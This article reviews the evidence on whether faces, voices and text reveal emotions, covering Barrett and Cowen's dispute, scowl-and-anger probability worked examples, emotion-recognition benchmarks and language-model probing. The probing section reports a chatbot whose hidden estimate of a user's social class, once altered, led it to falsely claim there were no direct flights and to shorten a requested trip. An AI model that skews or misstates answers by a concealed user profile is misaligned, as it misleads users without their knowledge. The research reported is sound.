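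### Actors and written scenes

Studies of posed expressions often give untrained people a one-line prompt, such as being insulted and feeling very angry, which invites a stereotype. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) instead used 604 photographs from two books in which the photographer Howard Schatz gave professional actors detailed scenes to play. In one scene, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. A group of 839 people rated the written scenes for 13 emotions without seeing the photographs, and three experts coded the action units in the actors' faces.

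The researchers then scored how closely each face matched the predicted expression. The score is twice the number of action units the two share, divided by the number in the face plus the number in the prediction. Suppose the predicted expression for anger has action units 4, 5, 7 and 23, and an actor shows 4, 7 and 25. They share two, so the score is 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. For most emotions, the typical score was below 0.4, which the researchers classed as weak. Fear, happiness, surprise and awe reached the moderate range, though only two scenes represented awe.

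Le Mau and colleagues report that the actors scowled in about 30% of the angry scenes, and that half of all their scowls came from angry scenes. Only 128 of the 604 scenes, or 21%, were angry, so seeing a scowl raised the probability that a scene was angry from 21% to about 50%.

To check whether the scenes were too mild to produce the full expressions, the researchers repeated the analysis on the 444 most intense scenes. The faces matched the prototypes no better, and an average of 77% of the matching faces came from scenes of a different emotion, up from 58%. However, the intense scenes tended to evoke more emotions at once, so a face that expressed fear in a scene of both fear and anger could count as an error.

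Two further groups judged the photographs, one seeing only the faces and the other seeing each face with its scene. Ratings of a face with its scene correlated more strongly with ratings of the scene alone (a median of 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66), so observers were relying more on the scene than on the face. The exception was anger, where the face contributed more than the scene to how angry people thought the character was.

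The study used still photographs, which lose timing and most head movement, and its actors may not have felt the emotions they portrayed. But actors need an audience to understand them, which should push them towards recognisable expressions. The variety in their expressions is therefore evidence against the idea that anger has a single facial expression, although a photographer choosing portraits for a book may have preferred unusual ones.

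### Six million videos

Cowen came to the dispute as a data scientist. In Emotion Researcher's *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, he recalls concluding that the problem was the data, not the theories. The data were too limited to decide between the theories, so scientists could interpret the same results in radically different ways.

Cowen and Keltner (2020) and colleagues at Google provided much more data in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*. English-speaking raters in India labelled the expressions in 186,744 short YouTube clips, and a neural network learned to reproduce their labels. The researchers kept the 16 expressions that it recognised best, such as amusement, awe, pain and triumph. A second network identified the situation in each video, such as a wedding or a fireworks display. The researchers ran both networks on three million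 videos from 144 countries. Cowen and Prasad (2021) explain in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* that the team preferred videos uploaded from mobile phones because these were more likely to show natural behaviour.

Each of the 16 expressions was associated with particular situations. For instance, amusement was more common in videos of practical jokes, and triumph was more common in videos of sporting events. The researchers measured how strongly each expression was associated with each situation in 12 world regions, then compared the regions. About 70% of the associations were common to all the regions, and neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones.

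The second network might have used people's faces to identify the situation, which would make the links partly circular. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on another three million videos, identifying situations only from titles and descriptions. The results were similar but slightly weaker, which Cowen put down to the text being a less accurate guide to what was happening.

This is the strongest evidence for the basic emotion camp, because it covers everyday life on a scale no laboratory could match. According to Yasmin Anwar's report for UC Berkeley, Keltner thinks it supports Darwin's theory that people everywhere express emotion in the face. Barrett called the use of video and context "absolutely a step forward" in Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, but objected to the labels. The raters all came from one country and chose from a list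 of emotion words, such as "anger", instead of descriptions, such as "scowl". The network could therefore have learned one culture's beliefs about faces and applied them worldwide.

Cowen replied that the study did not claim to infer what anyone felt. The same expression at a sporting event might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another. That answers part of Barrett's objection, but it also means the study cannot show whether a face reveals a feeling. The study measured perceived expressions and situations, and nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt.

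The 70% figure also does not measure reliability. If faces labelled "amused" appeared in 4% of practical-joke videos and 2% of other videos in every region, the association would be identical worldwide, yet 96% of the joke videos would contain no such face. Cowen and Keltner's result is therefore compatible with the low rates in the 2019 review.

For *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) recruited 5,833 people in six countries to imitate expressions from photographs and rate them in their own language. Using a neural network trained on the results, they found 28 distinct dimensions in the meanings people gave to facial movements. The study relied less on raters from a single culture than earlier work did, but participants still chose their ratings from lists of emotions and mental states.

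*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to studying felt emotion. It analysed 45,231 videos of reactions from people in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between emotional experiences, far more than a simple contrast between pleasant and unpleasant. This suggests that faces carry detailed information about experience, but not that a particular expression reliably indicates a particular feeling.

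### Why machine learning has not settled the dispute

Barrett and colleagues argue in a late 2026 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that machine learning has not settled the question but has reproduced the assumptions that each camp built into it. Northeastern Global News reported in November 2026 that scientists had hoped AI would settle it.

If people label every training clip with one of 16 emotions, the network will find a pattern for each, because its training rewards this. Barrett (2017) compares such a pattern to an average computed from a million photographs of desserts. The average may help an app recognise desserts, but it is not an essence that all desserts share. Likewise, a classifier can pick out angry faces fairly well even if no single expression is common to all anger. *Labels and Emotions* adds that psychologists of expression already worked with facial images and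 emotion labels, which suited machine learning very well.

Researchers can avoid the labels by having software group the data by similarity, a method called unsupervised learning. In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) compared this method with supervised learning, which uses the labels, on measurements of the brain, the body and people's reported experience. Le Mau and colleagues also grouped their scenes by emotional content, choosing the version in which the faces within each group were most alike. Only one of the 80 groups had faces resembling a single standard expression, that of fear.

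The criticism applies to this result too. The software could return any number of groups, and ten of the twelve most consistent ones contained only two to four photographs. A method that allows many small groups can easily produce the variety that Barrett's account predicts, just as a list of 16 labels makes a finding of 16 expressions more likely.

*Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that richer recordings from everyday life can help decide between theories. That seems right, provided the recordings include two things existing studies leave out, namely what people felt and how often they made each facial expression while feeling something else.

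The two camps may also be closer than they sound. The essay *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* argues that any correlation above zero refutes the extreme case against Ekman, and any correlation below one refutes the extreme case against Barrett. The meta-analysis's correlation of 0.31 refutes both. Someone building or using a detector needs to know how much a given expression should change their estimate of what a person feels.

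### How often does a scowl mean anger?

Whether outward behaviour reveals what a person feels depends partly on how often angry people scowl, and the published figures differ. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett puts the rate at about 25%. Le Mau and colleagues give about 30% from the same body of research. Another reported figure, for Western studies, is about 35%, which equals the highest rate for any emotion in the 2018 meta-analysis and is therefore best treated as the top of the range.

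Take 35% anyway, and suppose that 10% of people who are not angry also scowl and that 5% of people are angry at any given moment. These last two numbers are only illustrative. Among 2,000 people in a shopping street, 100 are angry and 35 of them scowl. Of the 1,900 who are not angry, 190 scowl. That makes 225 scowling people, of whom 35 are angry, or about 16%. In symbols:

P(angry | scowl) = (0.35 × 0.05) ÷ (0.35 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16

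A scowl raises the probability that a person is angry from 5% to 16%, so a system that called every scowling person angry would be wrong about five times in six. It would also miss 65 of every 100 angry people. The absence of a scowl is even weaker evidence, lowering the probability of anger only from 5% to about 4%.

If 25% of angry people scowled instead of 35%, the chance that a scowl means anger would fall only from 16% to 12%, so the disagreement over that figure matters little. How often people scowl when they are not angry matters much more. If only 2% of them did, a scowl would mean anger 48% of the time. Most studies do not report this rate.

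The actors provide a rough check on the illustrative 10% rate of scowling among people who aren't angry. If they scowled in 30% of the 128 angry scenes, they scowled in about 38 of them. If those were half of all their scowls, they also scowled in about 38 of the 476 other scenes, a rate of 8%. At the actors' rates, the probability that a scowling person on the shopping street is angry would also be about 16%. Half of the actors' scowls came in angry scenes mainly because anger was about four times as common in the books as on the imaginary street.

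Context can change the result by changing how common anger is or how often people scowl for other reasons. If 40% of callers to a complaints line are angry, and angry and non-angry people scowl at the same rates as before, 70% of those who scowl are angry. But suppose the people in the street are squinting at their phones in bright sunlight, and 30% of those who are not angry scowl. Then only 6% of those who scowl are angry, barely more than the 5% the system could have assumed without seeing their faces.

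A test set is also a context, with its own rate of anger. If it contains equal numbers of faces for each of the six standard emotions, one face in six is angry. With the original rates of scowling, a detector that labels every scowl as anger would be correct for 41% of scowls in that test, but only 16% in the street.

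## How accurate are systems that read emotion from faces, voices and video?

Suppose the shop tests an emotion detector on 1,000 clips of its customers. In 700 clips the customer is neutral, and each of the six standard emotions appears in 50. A program that always answers "neutral" is 70% accurate, although it never detects an emotion. This failure shows up in recall, which is the share of a category's clips that the program labels correctly. Recall is 100% for neutral and 0% for each emotion, so the average over the seven categories is 14%, no better than guessing.

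A second hypothetical detector labels 60% of the clips in every category correctly. Its accuracy is lower, at 60%, but its average recall is also 60%, and it names the right emotion in 180 of the 300 emotional clips. It also reports an emotion in 280 of the neutral clips, so at most 39% of the emotions it reports are correct (180 out of at least 460), for the same reason that most scowling people in the shopping street were not angry.

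Papers often report both measures under similar names. Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, define "unweighted" average recall as above, and a "weighted" version in which each category counts in proportion to its size. The weighted version is the same as accuracy. For the program that always answers "neutral", it is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0% = 70%. When a test has equal numbers of each emotion, the weighted and unweighted measures are equal.

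### Posed photographs

Systems do best on photographs of actors posing an emotion. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* tested three leading models of early 2025 on NimStim, a set of 672 photographs of 43 actors. GPT-4o chose the intended expression 86% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%, according to eMHIC's summary of the study, *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* GPT-4o and Gemini matched human judges overall. All three models did best on happy faces and worst on frightened ones, which they mistook for surprised ones in 36% to 52% of cases. The two look alike, with raised brows and wide eyes.

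Newer models have not obviously improved on this. In August 2026 AIMultiple, a technology research firm, tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 70 photographs with seven possible labels. They scored between 51% and 67%. AIMultiple used different photographs, so the lower scores do not mean that the models had got worse. An older OpenAI model had scored 69% on AIMultiple's 70 photographs in January. With so few photographs, chance could move a score by about 11 points either way, and none of the differences between the 12 models was statistically significant.

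The models recognised 89% of the happy faces but only 22% of the angry ones. Each emotion had only ten photographs, and some of the labels look doubtful. The models answered "sadness" in 59 of 60 attempts at one photograph labelled angry, and their answers contradicted the labels of five photographs in all. Leaving those five out would raise the best score to about 72%, still well short of the NimStim results.

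A low score can also come from a fault in the test. In an earlier run by AIMultiple, every model reached through one intermediary service scored between 7% and 21%, while every model reached directly scored between 51% and 63%. The firm now repeats the test without the photographs to confirm that the models are using them. The wording of the question also has a small effect. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 46.5% to 48.7% when the question asked for the person's "facial expression" instead of their "emotion".

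### Moving faces

Accuracy falls sharply when the actors talk. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues tested 11 systems that judge faces without sound: five neural networks built for the task, five small vision-language models and the commercial program FaceReader 10. The table gives their accuracy on two sets of photographs and two sets of video clips.

| Material | Average of 11 systems | Best system | FaceReader 10 |
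|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of 30 Polish actors (WSEFEP) | 73.6% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Still frames of 22 people at the peak of each expression (ADFES) | 74.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Clips of 24 professional actors speaking (RAVDESS) | 45.0% | 60.5% | 36.8% |
| Clips of 91 actors speaking (CREMA-D) | 36.1% | 48.7% | 14.9% |

The photographs were unusually easy to classify. The Polish set's creators picked 30 actors from 120 applicants, then kept the pictures in which independent judges agreed on the emotion and found it intense and pure. FaceReader's developers also use both photographic sets to demonstrate its accuracy. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues added the two video sets partly because FaceReader had not been trained on them.

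The face detector used for ten of the systems missed only 100 of about 565,000 frames in the hardest set, so missing faces do not explain the systems' failures. The scoring method may have hurt their results more. The systems labelled each frame separately, and the most frequent label became the answer for the clip, so frames of ordinary talking could outnumber those showing a brief scowl. FaceReader's 14.9% is below the 17% expected from guessing among that set's six labels, which raises doubts about the set-up, in which the researchers had joined all the clips into one long video.

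Other results still support the broader pattern. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues cite an earlier independent test in which FaceReader 8 scored up to 97% on standardised photographs and 31% on images taken in uncontrolled conditions. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* reports that another program, AFFDEX, judged whether an expression was pleasant or unpleasant with 73% accuracy on posed pictures and 55% on video.

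All the people in the table's four sets were acting. *Facial Emotion Recognition of 16 Distinct Emotions From Smartphone Videos* (Keinert, Pistrosch and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies that included spontaneous expressions. In one, the program FACET recognised 69.8% of posed expressions and 45.5% of spontaneous ones, while human observers recognised 62.0% and 39.4%. Both scored more than 20 percentage points lower on spontaneous expressions, which suggests that the main difficulty was in the faces rather than the software. A later comparison across 14 collections found that people and FACET both scored about 65%. But in another study, people outperformed eight automatic systems, with a precision of 72.5% against 53.9% on posed expressions.

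Keinert and colleagues also built their own system, using selfie videos in which 63 people, mostly students, conveyed 16 emotions on request. The system told positive emotions from negative ones about as well as three trained observers did (93% average recall against 91%). On individual emotions, it scored between 59% and 90%, while the observers scored between 87% and almost 100%. These are high scores for moving faces, but everyone who conveyed a given emotion spoke the same sentence, so the system could have learned the mouth movements of each sentence instead of the expression, even though it received no sound.

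### Voices and gestures

A low score may mean that the system is poor or that the clips are hard, and comparing it with human scores can help show which. In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026) gave three older Gemini models 36 clips of gestures and 42 of voices. The best model recognised 71% of the emotions in the gestures, significantly fewer than the 77% people recognised. It scored only 47% on the voices, but people did no better, at 45%.

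The overall scores don't show how much better the best model was at recognising pleasant emotions than unpleasant ones. From gestures, it recognised 85% of the pleasant emotions but only 59% of the unpleasant ones, while people recognised both about equally well, at 76% and 77%. None of the three models recognised "hurt" in a gesture, and two often mistook anger for disgust. The sets are small, so one difficult clip can account for an emotion's whole score. Still, Salas-Cáceres and colleagues found a similar bias in faces, where happiness was the easiest emotion in every set and several small vision-language models almost never recognised fear. A shop that relied on such a system would be most likely to miss unhappy customers, who most need its attention.

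### Video with sound

Han and colleagues compared 19 models on the 332 free-vocabulary clips described earlier. The labels record what the emotion seemed to be, which may not be what the person felt. One set of models scored 55% from the subtitles alone, 58% from the pictures alone and 47% from the sound alone. Combining all three gave 61%, only six points more than the subtitles alone. However, the audio model was fairly weak, and 20 of the clips had no sound.

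The best combinations of models and instructions scored about 70%. One of the highest-scoring combinations had a recall of 80% and a precision of 61%, so it found most of the reference emotions, but about two in five of the emotions it named were not on the reference list. Llama 3.1, a small model, named more emotions under one set of instructions, which raised its recall to 81% but lowered its precision to 57%.

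Most of those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 13 tasks and has since been extended to newer models. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 70.5 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 scored 66.5, compared with 25.4 for guessing. Progress between generations has been gradual. Google's smaller "Flash" models scored 61.3 in version 1.5, 62.3 in version 2.0 and 65.5 in version 3.0.

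The average covers very different tasks. Gemini 3.0 Pro detected sarcasm with 86% accuracy, but guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%. When choosing among seven emotions in a conversation between several people, Gemini 3.0 Flash was right 47% of the time. On acted speech with eight possible labels, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 72.1%, and Qwen2-Audio, a much smaller and older model built for sound, scored 71.7%. GPT-5.2, which received the pictures and text but no sound, scored 59.4%. For this task, access to the voice mattered more than a model's general ability.

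The clips were also easier than a random sample. Three graduate students relabelled each one, and the researchers kept it only if the majority agreed with the original label. This removes mistakes, but also the clips that people find ambiguous. Hu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the models remain well below human level, but people are bound to do well on clips chosen because people agreed about them.

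### When raters disagree

When raters disagree about a clip, a single label hides the disagreement. Suppose ten people watch the parcel customer's video, and six call the customer angry while four say disgusted. Most test sets would record "angry" and mark "disgusted" as wrong. If raters split this way on every clip, a system that always predicted the majority label would score 100%, while a person picked at random from the panel would score only 60% on average. The system would look far better than a human without detecting anything that people miss.

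Labels become unstable when raters are almost evenly split. *Understanding Naturalistic Facial Expressions with Deep Learning and Multimodal Large Language Models* gives the example of a face that people perceive as 51% angry and 49% disgusted. Another panel could easily reverse that majority, so no system could be expected to get much more than half of such labels right. Reporting both emotions would describe the face better, but a test that accepts only one answer gives no credit for this.

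Labels for posed expressions don't depend on a vote, but a system can still score higher than people against them. FaceReader scored 98.7% on the ADFES stills, while 119 psychology students who judged the videos the stills came from recognised 81% of the expressions on average. The comparison is not exact, because the students saw whole videos and FaceReader was given only the peak of each expression. But if people miss about a fifth of the intended expressions, a near-perfect score cannot mean that the software perceives faces as people do.

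### Scores against people's own reports

None of the scores so far shows whether a system's estimates match what people feel. Studies that check this find a closer match for valence than for arousal. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* compared FaceReader's estimates with participants' own ratings in two groups. The correlation for valence was 0.46 in the first group and 0.87 in the second, while neither group showed a significant correlation for arousal. In the second group, FaceReader's estimates also correlated more strongly with reported happiness (0.87) than with reported anger (0.60) or sadness (0.55).

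A correlation of 0.87 is impressive and shows that a face can be a good guide to how pleasant people say they feel. But the same program did much worse with different people in the other group's test, so one such figure can't be relied on much elsewhere. Neither correlation would change if the software rated everybody 20 points too happy.

The review *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* also concludes that facial software seems unsuited to measuring arousal. The software can distinguish a pleasant reaction from a neutral one about as well as electrodes on the facial muscles can, but it is less sensitive to unpleasant reactions. As described earlier, El-Tawil and colleagues' speech models were also weak on arousal. They predicted felt valence better, except when the subject mattered little to the speaker. In those cases, agreement fell close to zero in the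 unacted recordings. Many calls about parcels may matter little to the caller.

People find this task hard too. Keinert and colleagues cite a study in which human observers and software tried to recognise the emotions that others reported feeling while making spontaneous expressions. The observers did better than the software, but overall accuracy was low.

### Outside the laboratory

On a video call, a dim room, an angled phone or a mask may make a customer's face harder to read. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues note that FaceReader's face detector tends to fail in poor light or when the image quality is low. Masks made emotions harder for human observers to recognise in all nine studies reviewed in *Effects of face coverings on people and interactions in mental health settings*. They leave even less information for a system that relies on the mouth.

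Software can misread some people's resting faces as emotional. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* recorded 158 people and manually checked the videos with abnormally high readings. The software had mistaken eyebrow shape or make-up for sadness, naturally large eyes for fear, and the resting shape of some people's lips for disgust. The study excluded seven people with such readings, and another three who were drowsy or kept covering their faces. A shop using the software could not exclude customers in this way, and would probably not know which of them it was misreading.

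Systems are also less accurate on recordings unlike those they were trained on. The audio model that El-Tawil and colleagues trained on podcasts scored 0.65 against observers' ratings of arousal on other podcast clips, but only 0.48 on the unacted monologues. Training data can matter as much as the system's design. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues tested two copies of the same face network, trained on different collections of photographs, and one scored about ten points higher on both sets of video.

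Laboratory clips also don't show what happened beforehand. AIMultiple itself warns that naming the emotion on a still face is a different problem from judging how a customer feels on a support call. The shop could find out how well a detector would work on its own calls only by labelling a sample of them, keeping the ambiguous ones, and asking at least some of the customers how they had felt.

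## How do language models infer feelings from text?

When a customer complains in a chat window, the shop's system has only words to analyse, with no face or voice. Those words can be misleading. Most readers would take "Great, another Monday" as a complaint, although its only emotional word is cheerful. Both of the older methods of reading emotion in text can misread the sentence, and even a modern language model can only make a good guess.

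### From word lists to language models

The oldest method uses a list that links words to emotions. A program looks up each word of a message and counts the matches. If the list links "great" to joy and has no entry for "another" or "Monday", the program labels "Great, another Monday" joyful. Adding "Monday" as a sad word would fix this error but cause the program to label "See you on Monday" sad.

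Trained classifiers learn from labelled texts, much as face and voice classifiers learn from labelled clips. The better ones consider word order and context, so they can learn that "not great" is a criticism. "Great, another Monday" is harder because it has the same form as "Great, another present". A classifier will probably get it right only if its training examples included enough similar complaints. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) notes that the signs of sarcasm in text can be sparse and overlap with sincere language.

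A general language model learns by predicting the next word in text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic point out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Training to predict people's words therefore rewards a model for estimating their feelings, even if nobody has labelled them. The training text also contains many complaints about Mondays, so the model can work out that "great" is probably sarcastic when someone says it about a Monday.

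Researchers disagree about how well language models detect sarcasm. *RAM-SD* (2026) says they get the best results, but that they are sensitive to prompt wording and struggle with cultural nuance. *Sarc7* (2025), which tests seven types of sarcasm, describes their performance as generally poor. *The Register Gap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model, did worse than smaller models trained specifically for the task. Asking for step-by-step reasoning could even lower the score. However, specialized models have an advantage when the test resembles their training data. Many sarcasm datasets come from social media, so this advantage may not carry over to customer chats with a shop.

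Being able to recognise sarcasm in general would still not settle what this writer meant, because someone who has just started a job they love may be sincerely pleased that it is Monday.

### Reasoning from an event to a feeling

According to appraisal theory, an emotion follows from how a person judges an event, including whether they wanted it, whose fault it was and whether anyone can control it. In an example from the emotion-tracing study by Li and colleagues, a student who takes a poor exam result as proof of failure feels sad, while one who sees it as a chance to improve feels determined.

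The theory explains why customers can react differently to a late parcel. If the shop forgot to send it, the customer will probably be angry. A customer who typed the wrong address may feel embarrassed, and one whose parcel was delayed by snow may be resigned. A language model can use the same reasoning on a message with no emotional words, such as "It was for her birthday yesterday". The parcel did not arrive in time for the birthday, and a replacement cannot change that, so the customer is probably disappointed. If the shop had promised delivery by that day, the customer is probably angry too.

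*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) tested how well models make these connections. All the models linked emotions to whether an event helped or hindered someone's goals, but they struggled to link emotions to responsibility. Llama 3's ratings of who was to blame did not differ significantly between emotions, and OpenAI's o3 did not reliably match emotions with blame either. This weakness would make it harder to tell a customer who is angry with the shop from one who feels foolish.

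A model can also predict the right emotion without using appraisal. *CAREBench* (2026) changed the judgements behind an emotion and checked whether the models' predictions changed in the same direction as people's ratings. For negative emotions, predictions from Claude, GPT and Qwen models mostly changed in the same direction. Llama and PsyLLM predicted negative emotions reasonably well but responded less to the changes, so they may have relied more on familiar associations. All the models responded less consistently for positive emotions.

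### Emotional intelligence tests

Psychologists use short stories with multiple-choice answers to test how well people understand emotions. In one story, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. According to appraisal theory, the answer is relief, because something unwanted has ended.

Language models do very well on tests of emotional awareness and emotional intelligence. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard each scored 97 on a test of emotional awareness, compared with averages of 56 for French men and 59 for French women. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek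 V3. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people, mostly students, in the original validation studies.

| Test | Task | Models | People | Basis for the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Say what someone most likely feels, or what caused the feeling | 78% | 60% | Appraisal theory |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions a character feels | 85% | 67% | Typical signs of each emotion |
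| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in a difficult situation | 78% | 52% | Experts' judgement |
| GECo Regulation | Choose helpful thoughts for managing one's own emotions | 86% | 56% | Research on coping strategies |
| GECo Management | Respond to another person's emotions at work | 75% | 45% | Conflict management theory |

The models led by 18 percentage points on the first two tests, the only ones that are mainly about inferring what someone feels. They led by 26 to 30 points on the other three, which are about what to think or do.

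The models may have seen some of the questions during training, since the items for three of the tests are available online. But their lead was as large on GECo Regulation, whose items are under copyright, as on any other test. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. Raters found that 88% of the 105 new scenarios did not closely resemble any original, which suggests the model was not just repeating memorised questions.

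When 467 people took the original and new versions of the tests, the two were equally difficult on average, but some individual tests became much easier or harder. Scores rose from 69% to 93% on the STEM and fell from 68% to 47% on the GEMOK-Blends. ChatGPT-4 could write plausible questions but could not reliably judge how hard they were.

### The typical person and the actual customer

Alfonso is fictional, so the correct answers on these tests come from theories and experts rather than from him. A high score therefore shows knowledge of how people typically react. If 70% of people in Alfonso's position would feel relieved, a model that answers "relief" is always marked correct, but the same answer would be wrong for 30% of real employees whose supervisors had just left.

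*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) examines this gap between typical and individual reactions. The researchers took situations that participants in an older study had described, had GPT-4o add many more, and then had people check and edit them. This left 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. The researchers asked 72 Americans and eight language models to imagine being in these scenarios and feeling the named emotion, then to rate each one on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. Each person rated 30 scenarios. The researchers have since extended the study to newer models.

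The models' ratings for any one emotion were much more alike than people's. A simple classifier predicting the emotion from the ratings had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.63 to 0.80 for the models and 0.26 for people. GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newest commercial models tested, were among the models whose ratings varied least within an emotion.

Some of this difference is expected because the human ratings came from many people, while each model is a single rater. But ratings from different models also agreed more closely than ratings from groups of people did. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the variation among people, since individual differences in one half of the scenarios largely reappeared in the other half (a correlation of 0.66). Asking the models to play people of different nationalities made almost no difference. Asking them to rate someone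 else's situation, which is closer to judging a customer's feelings, made their ratings even more uniform.

When the researchers left out the name of the emotion, the models' interpretation differed from the intended one 47% of the time on average. The models answered in their own words, and another model sorted the answers into the 15 categories, so some of the wrong answers may have been close to the intended emotion. The study gives no equivalent figure for people, so it does not show that people would do better. But the researchers had checked the scenarios for clarity, so an error rate this high suggests that multiple-choice scores overstate how well the models infer emotions.

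The study of social media posts by Li and colleagues tested how well language models and strangers could identify the emotions posters felt, using the posters' own labels as the correct answers. Language models averaged an F1 of 0.40. Strangers of the poster's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and other strangers scored 0.28. The models' precision was only 0.38, the same as that of the demographically similar strangers, but they found more of the reported emotions, with a recall of 0.50 against 0.29. Telling the models the poster's age, gender and race improved their results only slightly. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and chose from 28 labels. Newer models may do better, but posts often leave out information about the poster that a reader would need to identify their emotions.

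### Probing a model for its picture of the user

Researchers can also look for a model's estimate of the user in its internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each word or part of a word. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the user from these numbers, without changing the model itself.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built probes for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. Their system, TalkTuner, displays the model's apparent estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class during a chat. The same method can be used to estimate feelings, although TalkTuner does not do this.

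The researchers first had language models write thousands of conversations with invented users, such as a teenager or an older adult. After each conversation, they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the 5,120 numbers that a layer produced at its end. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then converts the total, s, into a probability:

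p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%.

On invented conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. With 19 real users, accuracy across age, gender and education averaged 78% after six turns. Always guessing "adult woman with a degree" would have averaged at least 82%, because all 19 had degrees, at least 17 were in the "adult" age band and 11 were women. Over whole conversations, the estimates were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%).

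A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal numbers to see whether its answers changed. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened it to eight days after the participant made the same change. The hidden profile can therefore affect an answer without the user knowing.

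Other models probably form such profiles too. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) found that independently trained models arrange their estimates of users in similar ways. Probes can also detect emotion. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found patterns for emotions in models' internal activity that carried over to eight collections of text in five languages.

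### Representing other people's emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, represents emotions. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then averaged its internal activity over the stories for each word. They subtracted the average for all the emotions from each of these, which left a distinctive pattern for each emotion, called an emotion vector.

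The vectors also responded to emotions that a message did not name. A message about forgetting a mother's birthday activated the "guilty" vector. In another test, a user wrote that they felt great and that all their pain had gone after taking Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers, although the user sounded just as happy. The researchers interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation. A developer who used the vector to measure the user's mood would wrongly conclude that the user was terrified.

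The model also had one set of patterns for the emotions of whoever was currently speaking and another, almost unrelated set for the other speaker's. The same two sets appeared when the researchers replaced the user and the assistant with two generic characters. So when Claude replies to an upset customer, the customer's emotion should appear mainly in the "other speaker" patterns. But these patterns also seemed to include how the current speaker might react, so they don't represent the customer's feelings alone.

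The researchers also did not find a continuous record inside the model of anyone's mood, including the user's, that a developer could read at any moment. The vectors mostly represented whichever emotion was relevant to the current words. When a text mentioned two friends in different moods and later referred to one of them as "her", the vector for that friend's emotion became active again. The model can still recover how someone felt from earlier messages.

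Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, dispute Anthropic's description of these patterns as "functional emotions". Among other objections, they argue that a consistent pattern for fear looks like a learned concept of fear, whereas the same event may frighten one person, excite another and leave a third indifferent. A concept of fear helps a model interpret a message, but it is not enough to determine which of these reactions the writer had.

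### Dialect, understatement and silence

A model can also misread a message because the writer's community uses words differently. *The Register Gap* reports that in Nigeria, switching from Standard English to Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm, which tests written only in English do not capture. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the United States, "You're a fool" can be friendly banter among African Americans but sound like an insult to white readers.

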